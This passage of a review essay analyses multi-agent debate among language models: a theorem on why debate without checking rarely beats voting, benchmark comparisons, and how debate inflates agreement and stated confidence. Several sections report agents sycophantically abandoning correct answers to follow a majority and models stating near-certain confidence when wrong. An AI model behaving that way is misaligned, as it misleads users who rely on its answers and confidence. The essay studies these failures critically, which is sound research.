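This result applies to the average agent. Debate can leave that agent's accuracy unchanged and still make the panel's vote less accurate and more confident. Suppose five agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. As in Panel A, each is right 60% of the time and their first vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because the same chance mix of first-round answers has now influenced all five agents. The panel's confidence, measured by the mean vote share, rises from 0.70 to 0.72. If the starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so that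 peers' answers count for more, the vote's accuracy falls to 64.6% and the mean vote share rises to 0.75.

The weights are not essential to the argument. Suppose each agent looks at one randomly chosen peer and adopts its answer with probability w. A share (1 − p) × p × w of the agents then goes from wrong to right, and an equal share goes from right to wrong. Now let agents adopt right answers with probability w₁ and wrong ones with probability w₀:

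expected change in p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

Under this rule, debate improves the average agent only if agents adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones. Agents that check their peers' steps would do this, because they will accept a sound derivation more often than a faulty one. The agents in Choi and colleagues' model cannot check steps because they count answers and ignore reasons. The theorem therefore describes debate without such checking, and whether real agents do it is a question for experiments.

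Choi and colleagues estimated how much better debate could be if agents never abandoned a right answer, using the answer key to lock in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% of a plain vote. Because the answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried having each agent take the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised accuracy after three rounds from 71.1% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote. Following the majority can bring a debate's accuracy close to that of the initial vote, but it gives the agents no way to exceed it.

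### Replies to the theorem

Most replies accept the proof but change the debate procedure so that the theorem no longer applies. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting from more diverse answers, so that a right one is more likely to be present, and giving confident agents more influence. The second change helps right answers spread, provided that confident agents are more likely to be right. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a leader revises an answer in response to supporters' critiques. This breaks the symmetry that the theorem needs, but the revisions can make answers better or worse, and they improve them only if the leader uses the critiques well. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a fixed list of possible answers and so does not cover open-ended writing.

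Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, object that a debate with no drift is useless when most agents share a misconception. They collected questions that a single agent answered correctly in fewer than 40% of its runs, then compared voting with debate on them. In their first comparison, voting was right 14.0% of the time and ordinary debate 22.1%. They conclude that debate is indispensable on such questions.

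That conclusion does not follow, because debate without any verification would also beat voting there. If each of five agents is right 20% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right only 5.8% of the time. With starting weights of 1 and 4, one exchange under Choi and colleagues' rule raises that to 8.0%, though the average agent does not improve at all. Copying weakens the vote's tendency to amplify whatever most agents believe. This helps on questions selected because most agents get them wrong, and hurts on the rest. A better test is whether debate also beats a single agent, and here the results differ by model:

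| Average accuracy on the hard questions | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1% | 52.8% |
| Vote of five | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary debate | 28.6% | 47.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, three rounds | 43.3% | 60.6% |

Copying alone would not explain GPT-4o-mini's gain from debate. Qwen3's debate result fell between those of the vote and the single agent, as expected if the agents only copied each other's answers.

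The method in the last row asks each agent to predict what its peers believe, and gives more weight to agents that predict well. In theory, an agent that recognizes a common mistake can also predict that others will make it, while agents that make the mistake expect everyone to agree with them. (The paper reports an average of 49.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but its six benchmark scores average 43.3%.) Four fifths of the agents run at a low temperature, so that they reproduce the model's usual answer, and the rest get critical-thinking personas and more randomness. This setup favors the method because the questions were chosen for having a wrong usual answer, so dissenters have a better chance of being right. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on full benchmarks, where the usual answer is mostly right.

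### Accuracy after debate and after voting

Du and colleagues proposed debate among language models in 2023. That same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that debate did worse than self-consistency when both used the same number of responses.

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison since then. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, allowing about six model calls per question. Each method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. Debate methods came first on the other two, competition mathematics (75.9% against 74.0%) and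 a collection of human exams (68.9% against 67.1%).

Part of debate's deficit comes from prompting. The self-consistency prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which two of the debate methods, including Du and colleagues', lacked. That instruction alone raised a single GPT-4o-mini agent's score from 65% to 81% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and adding it to the debate methods improved their results too. The other three methods already included step-by-step reasoning and still usually did worse than self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues traced the losses to debates that overturned right answers. The methods that corrected the most errors also overturned many right answers, and the methods that changed answers less readily did little of either.

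In Choi and colleagues' benchmarks, a vote of five Qwen agents was right on 99% of simple arithmetic problems, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three. A single agent scored 81%, and copying alone should not have taken the panel below that, so wrong answers must have spread more easily than right ones. On the five benchmarks other than arithmetic and grade-school word problems, debate was 1.3 points ahead of voting for Qwen and 1.4 points behind for Llama, so the theorem's prediction of no average change looks about right there. The large losses came on arithmetic, where checking a peer's work should be easiest.

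In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. They formed ten three-agent panels from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, and compared each panel's vote before and after two rounds of debate on three tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points on both common-sense questions, where all ten panels got worse, and MMLU, where seven did. On grade-school word problems, six panels improved and average accuracy barely changed (+0.3 points), which fits the idea that debate does less harm when agents can check the reasoning steps. With 100 questions per task, many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten panels got worse on common-sense questions by chance.

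The effect of debate depended heavily on which models were on the panel. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the score changed by less than a point on every task. The largest fall, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, was in a panel of only the two weaker models. Adding one weak agent to two strong ones usually lowered the score by a point or two.

The clearest evidence that debate can improve agents' answers comes from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of small and mid-sized models work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie, and which may do either. The models first answered alone, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers as they went. On puzzles with four characters, the team's vote was entirely right 17% of the time before debate and 69% after. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%.

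Some of that gain has other explanations. Wu and colleagues compared the final vote with the team's own first vote, not with a pool of independent samples using the same compute. They also didn't test agents revising alone, and working through a puzzle one character at a time might have helped even without peers. When a team could not agree on a character, a separate supervisor such as GPT-5 broke the tie. But the tiebreaker cannot explain why individual agents' average accuracy on the four-character puzzles rose from 35% to 77%. Conformity cannot explain it either, because the first majority was right only 17% of the time and following it would have made the average agent worse.

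Stronger reasoning may change how debate compares with revising alone, by making agents less likely to change their answers. *The Cost of Consensus*, the study in which a Ministral model did far better revising alone than debating, also tested a small Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering. The Qwen3 model changed 2–6% of its answers during debate, compared with 42–90% for models of similar size without such reasoning. On a hard subset of MMLU, it scored 86% at first, 87% after revising alone and 90% after debate, which used 14.6 times as many tokens as a single agent. On hard arithmetic problems, though, the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 75% to 73% after debate. The samples were small, so neither difference is strong evidence. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which tested open-weight models, found that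 debate did only slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

### Conformity and persuasion

An agent may switch to a peer's answer because it found the peer's reasoning better (persuasion) or because others held that answer (conformity). The difference matters for confidence because the agent's agreement adds some evidence for the answer if it has checked the argument, but no new evidence if it has only copied the others.

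In one exchange that Zhang and colleagues recorded, three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched to the other answer, so the majority changed to "laughter" although no agent had made a new argument. One of the two agents that switched to "laughter" did so partly because another agent had chosen it.

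Counts of how often agents switch answers during debate suggest conformity but do not prove it. Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Wu and colleagues found that agents who started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When facing a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 4% in one team. But a sensible agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence would also give way more often when outnumbered. Deference is a mistake among copies of the same model because their errors are correlated.

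Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, and most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because sound arguments about a puzzle with one solution mostly lead to the right answer. Agents that follow them will mostly be right whether or not the arguments persuaded them.

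Controlled experiments separate the effect of peers' answers from the effect of their arguments by changing what the agent sees. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shows agents their peers' answers either alone or with the reasoning behind them. When agents see only the answers, the peers' arguments cannot have caused a switch, and the difference between the two conditions measures what the arguments add. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also separates the answer from the reasoning in each message, and makes the agent answer immediately after reading, before it writes any reasoning of its own. If the agent switches at that point, its later explanation cannot have caused the change.

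Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents favor correctness over agreement by promising them a payoff for each correct answer. The idea came from surveys in which paying people for accuracy reduces partisan bias. Agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Either a tendency to favor agreement was not the cause, or promising a payoff in a prompt does not affect a language model the way money affects people.

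*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for traces of an agent's original view in the model's internal activity after the agent has given in to a unanimous majority. Answering the questions requires an intermediate fact, and the researchers check whether the model still represents the fact behind the agent's original answer. Three of the four models tested did, and they also represented the fact behind the peers' answer. The fourth, a Llama model, showed almost no trace of the original fact while the agent could see its own earlier answer, but the trace appeared when the researchers hid or removed that answer. A trace does not prove that the agent still believes its first answer, since an agent that had weighed both sides and changed its mind might also represent both facts.

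Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it also changed how often it gave in to the majority. For one small Qwen model, the rate rose from 8% to 89%. Whether an agent gives in can therefore depend heavily on a formatting choice unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

Agents in failed debates often agree too soon. Pitre and colleagues labelled the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A wrong framing persisted through the debate in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Consensus errors increased in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers, and later discussion often reinforced the mistake.

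## Agreement as a measure of confidence before and after debate

Debate usually makes agents agree more, which raises the vote share. This improves calibration if the vote share was too low beforehand and worsens it if the vote share was already high enough. The invented panels A and B from earlier give the two extreme cases. Suppose that in both, discussion ends with every agent adopting the panel's most frequent answer.

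If Panel A's agents all adopt the majority answer, the panel is still right 68.3% of the time, but its confidence is now 100% on every question. If they instead all copy one agent picked at random, they are right only 60% of the time, with the same 100% confidence. For Panel B, whose wrong answers never match, 100% confidence almost exactly matches the panel's accuracy.

| | Panel A, independent | Panel A, unanimous | Panel B, independent | Panel B, unanimous |
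|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Mean vote share | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same rise in agreement makes Panel A's ECE much worse and brings Panel B's close to zero. In both, vote share no longer discriminates between correct and wrong answers. Before the discussion, every wrong answer in Panel B had a vote share of 0.1, so a user could have caught the errors by looking for panels in which no two answers matched. Afterwards, the few wrong answers have the same vote share as the correct ones.

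Panel B also benefits only because its agents converge on the most frequent answer. If they all copied the same randomly chosen agent, they would be right half the time with 100% confidence. The ECE would be 0.50, about as large as before, but from overconfidence instead of underconfidence.

If debate raises the average vote share from v to v′ and leaves accuracy at a, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrinks only if

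a > (v + v′) / 2

Panel A's accuracy of 0.68 is below its midpoint of 0.85, while Panel B's accuracy of 0.99 is above its midpoint of 0.75. ECE is at least as large as this gap, and it can be larger because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others cancel out in the averages but not in ECE.

### Twenty agents and five patterns of communication

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* measured the ECE of vote share with and without communication. Its 20 agents paired each of four small open-weight models from different developers (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi) with each of five prompting styles, such as answering directly, planning first or recalling similar problems. They answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied reasoning tasks).

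In the debate pattern, each agent answered alone, read a list of the other agents' answers, and answered again. The study compared this pattern with independent voting and three others. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of ECE across the benchmarks and how much each pattern added to the correlation between two agents' errors.

| Pattern | What agents see | Mean ECE | Spread | Added error correlation |
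|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | All the other agents' first answers | 0.146 | 0.083 | +0.118 |
| Tree | Two answers from the level below | 0.148 | 0.061 | +0.068 |
| Hub | One agent sees all the other answers | 0.176 | 0.080 | +0.012 |
| Independent | Nothing | 0.180 | 0.086 | – |
| Chain | All earlier answers in the sequence | 0.195 | 0.163 | +0.179 |

Debate had the lowest average ECE, 0.034 below independent voting. This difference is small compared with the variation between benchmarks, and with only five benchmarks it could be due to chance. Still, the result is clear evidence against the idea that debate always makes vote share less calibrated.

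It is also surprising because debate made the agents fail together more often. Without communication, two agents with different models and prompts had an error correlation of about 0.35, and debate raised it to about 0.47. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 20 agents are equivalent to about 2.6 independent agents without communication and about 2.0 after debate.

Lower ECE and more correlated errors can occur together for the reason Panel B illustrates. The study tracked how often individual agents changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

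| Benchmark | Right answers that turned wrong | Wrong answers that turned right | Change in average agent's accuracy | Panel accuracy, independent → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9% | 54.7% | +5.9 points | 94.7% → 94.7% |
| TriviaQA | 5.4% | 39.6% | +7.4 points | 83.7% → 84.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 15.0% | 28.7% | +2.8 points | 72.5% → 76.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2% | 20.2% | +4.2 points | 41.5% → 46.9% |
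| TruthfulQA | 25.6% | 11.1% | +3.2 points | 20.0% → 23.7% |

The first two columns have different denominators, so one cannot subtract them directly. On GSM8K, the figures imply that about 81 of every 100 individual answers were right before debate. About 5 of these turned wrong and 11 of the other 19 turned right, for a total of about 86. The panel's own accuracy did not change, but debate brought more agents over to answers the panel was already giving, which moved the vote share closer to the 95% it should have been.

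On TruthfulQA, about 22 of every 100 individual answers were right at first. Debate turned 5 or 6 of these wrong and corrected about 9 of the others. Accuracy therefore rose, even though a right answer was more than twice as likely to become wrong as a wrong answer was to be corrected. Most agents were still wrong after debate, and when they agreed, it was mostly on a misconception. The chain did worst, turning 32% of right answers wrong. Its very poor calibration on TruthfulQA accounts for much of its high average ECE and wide spread.

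The study calls Panel B's error "diversity-induced under-confidence" and the error that arises when agents copy a wrong answer "communication-induced over-confidence". The second name is a little too narrow, because vote share can also be far too high without communication, as it was for GPT-4.1's independent samples on graduate-level science questions.

The TruthfulQA results may exaggerate the overconfidence, because the grading compares free-text answers with reference answers and may have marked some acceptable answers wrong. When a language-model judge estimated the probability that each panel answer was right, it rated the TruthfulQA answers so highly that its ECE was 0.55. Grading errors could explain this, but the judge could also have made the same mistakes as the panel.

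Recalibrating vote share with Platt scaling cut its ECE on held-out questions from 0.180 to 0.082, averaged over all five patterns. The best simple method cut it to 0.070. The correction has to differ between kinds of question, because confidences must be raised on GSM8K and lowered on TruthfulQA. Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.73, because AUROC depends only on the order of confidences, which Platt scaling preserves.

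The study's own fitted corrector, a neural network, did better, with an ECE of 0.056 and an AUROC of 0.84. Its inputs include who saw whose answers, how often each pair of agents failed together on similar training questions, and how the same agents answered without communication. The title credits the last of these, but adding the comparison with independent answers raised AUROC only from 0.813 to 0.819. It is also uncertain whether the other gains come from modeling dependence between agents, because the network receives a numerical summary of each answer's text, which may help it identify the kinds of question the panel often gets wrong. That would fit its gains over plain vote share, which were large on the mixed tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (0.66 to 0.90) and tiny on GSM8K (0.83 to 0.84).

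We can't tell from ECE alone whether debate made agreement less informative about which answers were wrong. Some indirect evidence comes from a rival corrector that relies mainly on summaries of disagreement and was trained on four patterns, then tested on the fifth. Its AUROC was 0.75 on independent votes, 0.70 on debates and 0.67 on chains, so it separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the two patterns where errors were most correlated. The evidence is indirect because the training data also changed from test to test.

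### Ten copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* suggests the opposite. Each panel consisted of ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. The panels answered questions from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less common ones, and MMLU-Hard, a set of four-option questions from difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The study used 1,017 problems for Qwen on GSM-Hard and 100 for every other combination of model and benchmark, and ran each combination three times.

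Each trial had three rounds, and agents answered independently in the first. In debate, each agent then read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidences and shortened reasoning. One control was the private revision described earlier. In the other, agents read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether longer prompts alone harm calibration.

The study reports the average vote share and the accuracy of the vote, but not ECE. The gap between the first two is a lower bound on ECE.

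| | Alone: vote share | Alone: accuracy | Gap | Debate: vote share | Debate: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 73.0% | 61.0% | 12.0 | 83.5% | 58.8% | 24.7 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 55.2% | 48.3% | 6.9 | 42.3% | 20.7% | 21.6 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 46.5% | 41.0% | 5.5 | 67.6% | 39.3% | 28.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 81.7% | 66.7% | 15.0 | 90.1% | 60.7% | 29.4 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 84.1% | 65.3% | 18.8 | 83.5% | 62.0% | 21.5 |
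| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 | 79.6% | 45.0% | 34.6 |

Vote share overstated accuracy more after debate than after private revision in all six comparisons. Accuracy was also lower after debate in all six, though neither of Llama's differences was statistically significant. Adding unrelated text to the prompt did less harm than debate, with gaps between 0 and 18 points, so prompt length cannot explain the whole effect.

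Qwen and Llama fit the usual account of debate, in which agents agree more without being right more often. Ministral's agents instead agreed less after debate than after revising alone. Their vote share still overstated their accuracy, because accuracy had fallen even more than agreement. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had a correct answer changed it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses.

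Varying how many peers each Qwen agent could see gives a cleaner test of the effect of communication. On MMLU-Hard, seeing more peers raised the panel's confidence, measured by vote share, from 82% with two peers to 85% with four and 90% with nine, while accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%.

Debate made the vote less accurate even where it made individual agents more accurate. On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after revising alone. Voting added 7.0 points to the accuracy of the agents that revised alone but only 2.7 points to that of the debaters, whose errors had become too similar for a vote to correct.

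The study attributes the convergence to sycophancy and reports that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority answer. That figure overstates conformity because it counts every agent whose answer matches its peers' most common answer, including agents that started with it. In the condition with unrelated text, the figure was about 25% on four-option questions, the rate expected by chance.

The agents also stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Before debate, most of these numbers were exactly 100, which made them nearly useless. After debate, Ministral's agents on GSM-Hard reported an average confidence of 98% and were right 14% of the time. Compared with private revision, debate increased the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in three of the six cases and reduced it in the other three. Right answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones after both private revision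 and debate, but the difference was smaller after debate in all six cases. It ranged from 2.5 to 9.3 points after private revision and from 0.5 to 7.4 points after debate.

All the models in these comparisons are small and old by current standards. The same problem was worse in a limited test with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard. After debate, the panel's vote share was 96.5% and its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 79.3% and 63.0% after private revision. No debating team changed its answer between the second and third rounds.

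The results also depend on the sampling temperature and the limit on response length. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the accuracy of Qwen's private revision on MMLU-Hard from 66.7% to 60.0%, which erased its lead over debate (61.7%). An early version of the experiment cut off long responses, which made debate look 26 points worse than private revision for Ministral on MMLU-Hard. With a higher length limit, the difference was 3 points.

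### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different baselines. The study with 20 agents compared debate with the agents' independent answers, while *The Cost of Consensus* compared it mainly with private revision. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Before any exchange, Qwen's ten copies had an average vote share of 58.4% on GSM-Hard. At least one copy had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so the vote could be right no more often than that, and the vote share exceeded its accuracy by at least about 19 points. If the vote was only as accurate as a single agent (25.6%), the excess was 33 points. The excess was 25 points after debate and 12 after private revision.

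Debate may have improved Qwen's calibration on these problems compared with independent answers. It looks harmful when compared with private revision, which improved calibration more. Similarly, on MMLU-Hard, vote share was already 87.2% in the first round. Debate raised it by 3 points, while private revision lowered it by 5 or 6. The 20-agent study had no private revision, so some of the benefit it found may come from answering a second time rather than from reading other agents' answers.

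The right baseline depends on the question. A user who has ten independent answers and is deciding whether to let the agents debate should compare debate with those answers. Testing whether communication itself does harm requires the private-revision control.

The difficulty of the questions matters as much, because scattered errors allow debate to improve calibration only if the panel's most frequent answer is usually right. GSM8K and GSM-Hard both have numerical answers, so wrong answers can scatter on either. The 20-agent panel was right on 95% of GSM8K problems, far above any midpoint that debate could produce. On GSM-Hard, Llama's accuracy was about 40%, well below the 57% midpoint between its vote shares of 46.5% after private revision and 67.6% after debate.

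The panels also differed in how much their members gained from debate. In the mixed panel, the average agent became more accurate on all five benchmarks. Among copies of one model, the average agent did better in debate than alone in only three of the six cases. However, *The Cost of Consensus* also tested two mixed teams on both tasks, and debate did worse than private revision in three of the four cases. The exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents, which reached 62% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50% after private revision.

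*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) proposes a mathematical model for conflicting results of this kind. In the model, a team's outcome depends on how often an agent is right on its own and how often agents withhold disagreement. For some combinations of these rates, discussion corrects a wrong initial majority, and for others the team settles on a wrong answer. The model concerns accuracy, but it also matters for confidence because both outcomes can end in full agreement, so the final vote share can't be used to tell which occurred.

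The two studies also summarize calibration differently. The 20-agent study averages ECE over benchmarks where vote share is too low and others where it is too high. Debate could lower that average by correcting underconfidence on GSM8K and TriviaQA, even if it worsened overconfidence on TruthfulQA. The average result may therefore not apply to a user whose questions resemble only one of these benchmarks.

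### Unanimity that debate creates

A unanimous answer is better evidence when the agents have not communicated than when they reached it through discussion. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides counts that allow a direct comparison. In that study, three larger models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions over four rounds, answering independently in the first.

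The agents agreed from the start on 2,195 questions, and about 5% of these ended with a unanimous wrong answer. They disagreed at first on the other 1,963, and by the last round 469 of these had a unanimous wrong answer. The totals imply that about 1,825 of the initially split panels became unanimous, so roughly a quarter of the agreements that debate created were wrong. After the debate, initial agreement and agreement reached through debate both have a vote share of 100%.

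Debate still raised this panel's accuracy from about 80% at the first vote to 84% at the last, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. The exchange between models may explain little of this gain, because DeepSeek-R1 reached about 83% by revising its answers alone over the same number of rounds.

Meanwhile vote share became a much worse measure of confidence. Before debate, a unanimous vote was right about 95% of the time and a split vote about 63%, close to the vote shares of 100% and two thirds. Treating every split as two against one gives the following estimates:

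| | First vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 53% | 97% |
| ECE of vote share | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| AUROC of vote share | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Brier score after ideal recalibration | 0.136 | 0.129 |

After debate, the panel resembles the unanimous debate B from the earlier example. The result in the last row is still slightly better after debate, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in discrimination. Someone who must act on every answer would prefer the debated ones, but there is reason to keep the first votes if doubtful answers can go to a human reviewer.

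Debate did less damage to the panel's other confidence signals. Each agent also stated a probability for every option, and Wang and colleagues averaged these across agents. Flagging every unanimous answer with an averaged probability below 0.95 would have caught 79% of the unanimous errors, but would also have flagged 27% of the correct unanimous answers. The need for such a check varied widely by subject. In law, 35% of the initially split panels agreed on a wrong answer after debate, compared with 12% in mathematics.

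*Who Convinced Whom?* found the same kind of false unanimity after controlling for the effect of reconsidering an answer. It compared three rounds of debate with three rounds of private revision, using panels of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B on questions about knowledge, values and safety. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma. Accuracy was about one point higher than in the first vote for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear change for Llama. Qwen's debating panels were wrong on 10.8% of questions, so about nine in ten of their errors were unanimous.

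Debate usually consolidated the first majority. Panels that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the original majority answer 73–83% of the time. For Qwen, the rate was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so panels were no more likely to follow the majority when it was right. When Qwen's first majority was wrong, the panel ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after private revision.

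Longer debates made the agents' votes almost entirely redundant. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that revised alone. By then, between 94% and 99% of the debating panels were unanimous, compared with about 36% of panels whose agents revised alone. *Refine and Align* (2025) reports a similar drawback for systems that answer questions about images, where adding debate rounds raised ECE from 0.146 to 0.188. Its researchers settled on a single round.

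Stronger reasoning does not reliably prevent false agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, with each agent starting from one participant's answer. The agents reached full agreement more often than the people did, by 34 points in chat mode and 44 points in reasoning mode. After Shao changed the puzzle so that models could not rely on a memorized solution, the reasoning-mode groups agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. The agents did have poor starting points, because people usually get this puzzle wrong at first.

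In *The Cost of Consensus*, the small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had a vote share of about 98% after debate on both tasks. It was right 90% of the time on MMLU-Hard and 72% on GSM-Hard, so the vote share, taken as confidence, was too high by about 8 and 26 points respectively. Since its agents rarely changed their answers, most of this agreement must have existed before they communicated.

None of these panels included the strongest models of late 2026. Higher accuracy would make false unanimity rarer and lower the ECE of a panel that always agrees, which equals its error rate. Such a panel would have an ECE of 0.03 on questions it gets right 97% of the time and 0.40 on problems it solves 60% of the time. The vote share would not help a user find the wrong answers in either case.

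## The confidence that models state during debate

Even in a unanimous panel, each agent can report a confidence score. That score could in principle fall when a peer raises a good objection and rise when a peer confirms the answer. Whether it does depends partly on how models produce these scores.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers usually ask for a model's confidence by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models to answer a question and then rate their confidence as an integer on a scale from no confidence to absolute certainty. Other researchers ask for confidence in a separate prompt after the model answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses both a 0–100 scale and a set of named confidence classes.

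When models state confidence on a 0–100 scale, they mostly report values near the top. The six models that Dai and Wang tested, released in 2025 and 2026, each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Small models are worse, with those of 3 to 9 billion parameters reporting near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

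High accuracy explains some of this clustering, but not the gap between 100 and 79. Dai and Wang think the number models state most often is partly a default, reflecting habitual wording more than an assessment. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' stated confidence stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Training may add to the problem, since Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on human preferences makes models express high certainty even when they are wrong.

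Models also favor answers that appear as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four numbers should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and to between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. In a debate, an agent's earlier answer often appears in the prompt as its own words while its peers' answers appear in a user's message, so the format alone could make the agent more confident in its own answer.

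Clustering harms discrimination less than calibration, because a drop from 100 to 95 can still carry information. Dai and Wang's models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88. But the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers can also be tiny. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents gave 24,500 first-round answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and their stated confidence averaged 99.5 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. Only 75% of the answers were right, so stated confidence was about 24 points too high on average. It also barely predicted which agents would conform. Agents that later adopted a peer's bare answer had an average initial confidence of 96.7, compared with 97.4 for agents that kept their own answer.

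### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can read confidence from those probabilities without asking for it. In a multiple-choice question, they take the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer response of T tokens, they usually average the log-probabilities:

confidence = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | everything before it)]

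The probability a model assigns to its answer letter is a fairly direct measure of its confidence in the answer. The average probability over a long response mostly measures how predictable the wording is, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can have a high average.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probabilities that four models assigned to answer letters when answering without extended reasoning. Letter probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, typically by 0.20 in AUROC. For letter probabilities, the difference was about 0.02.

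Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that letter probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. In four reasoning models, too, confidence predicted commitment better than correctness. If stated confidence largely measures readiness to commit to an answer, it is awkward to rely on in debate, where prompts ask agents to defend their answers.

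Kumaran's AUROCs for stated confidence are much lower than Dai and Wang's. Kumaran's questions were harder (the four models answered 29–65% correctly, compared with 68–81% for Dai and Wang's models) and some of the models were older, so stated confidence may be more informative in easier settings. Token probabilities also have limits. Many companies do not release them, and *The Cost of Reasoning* found that extended reasoning usually made them less well calibrated.

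### Two opponents who both expect to win

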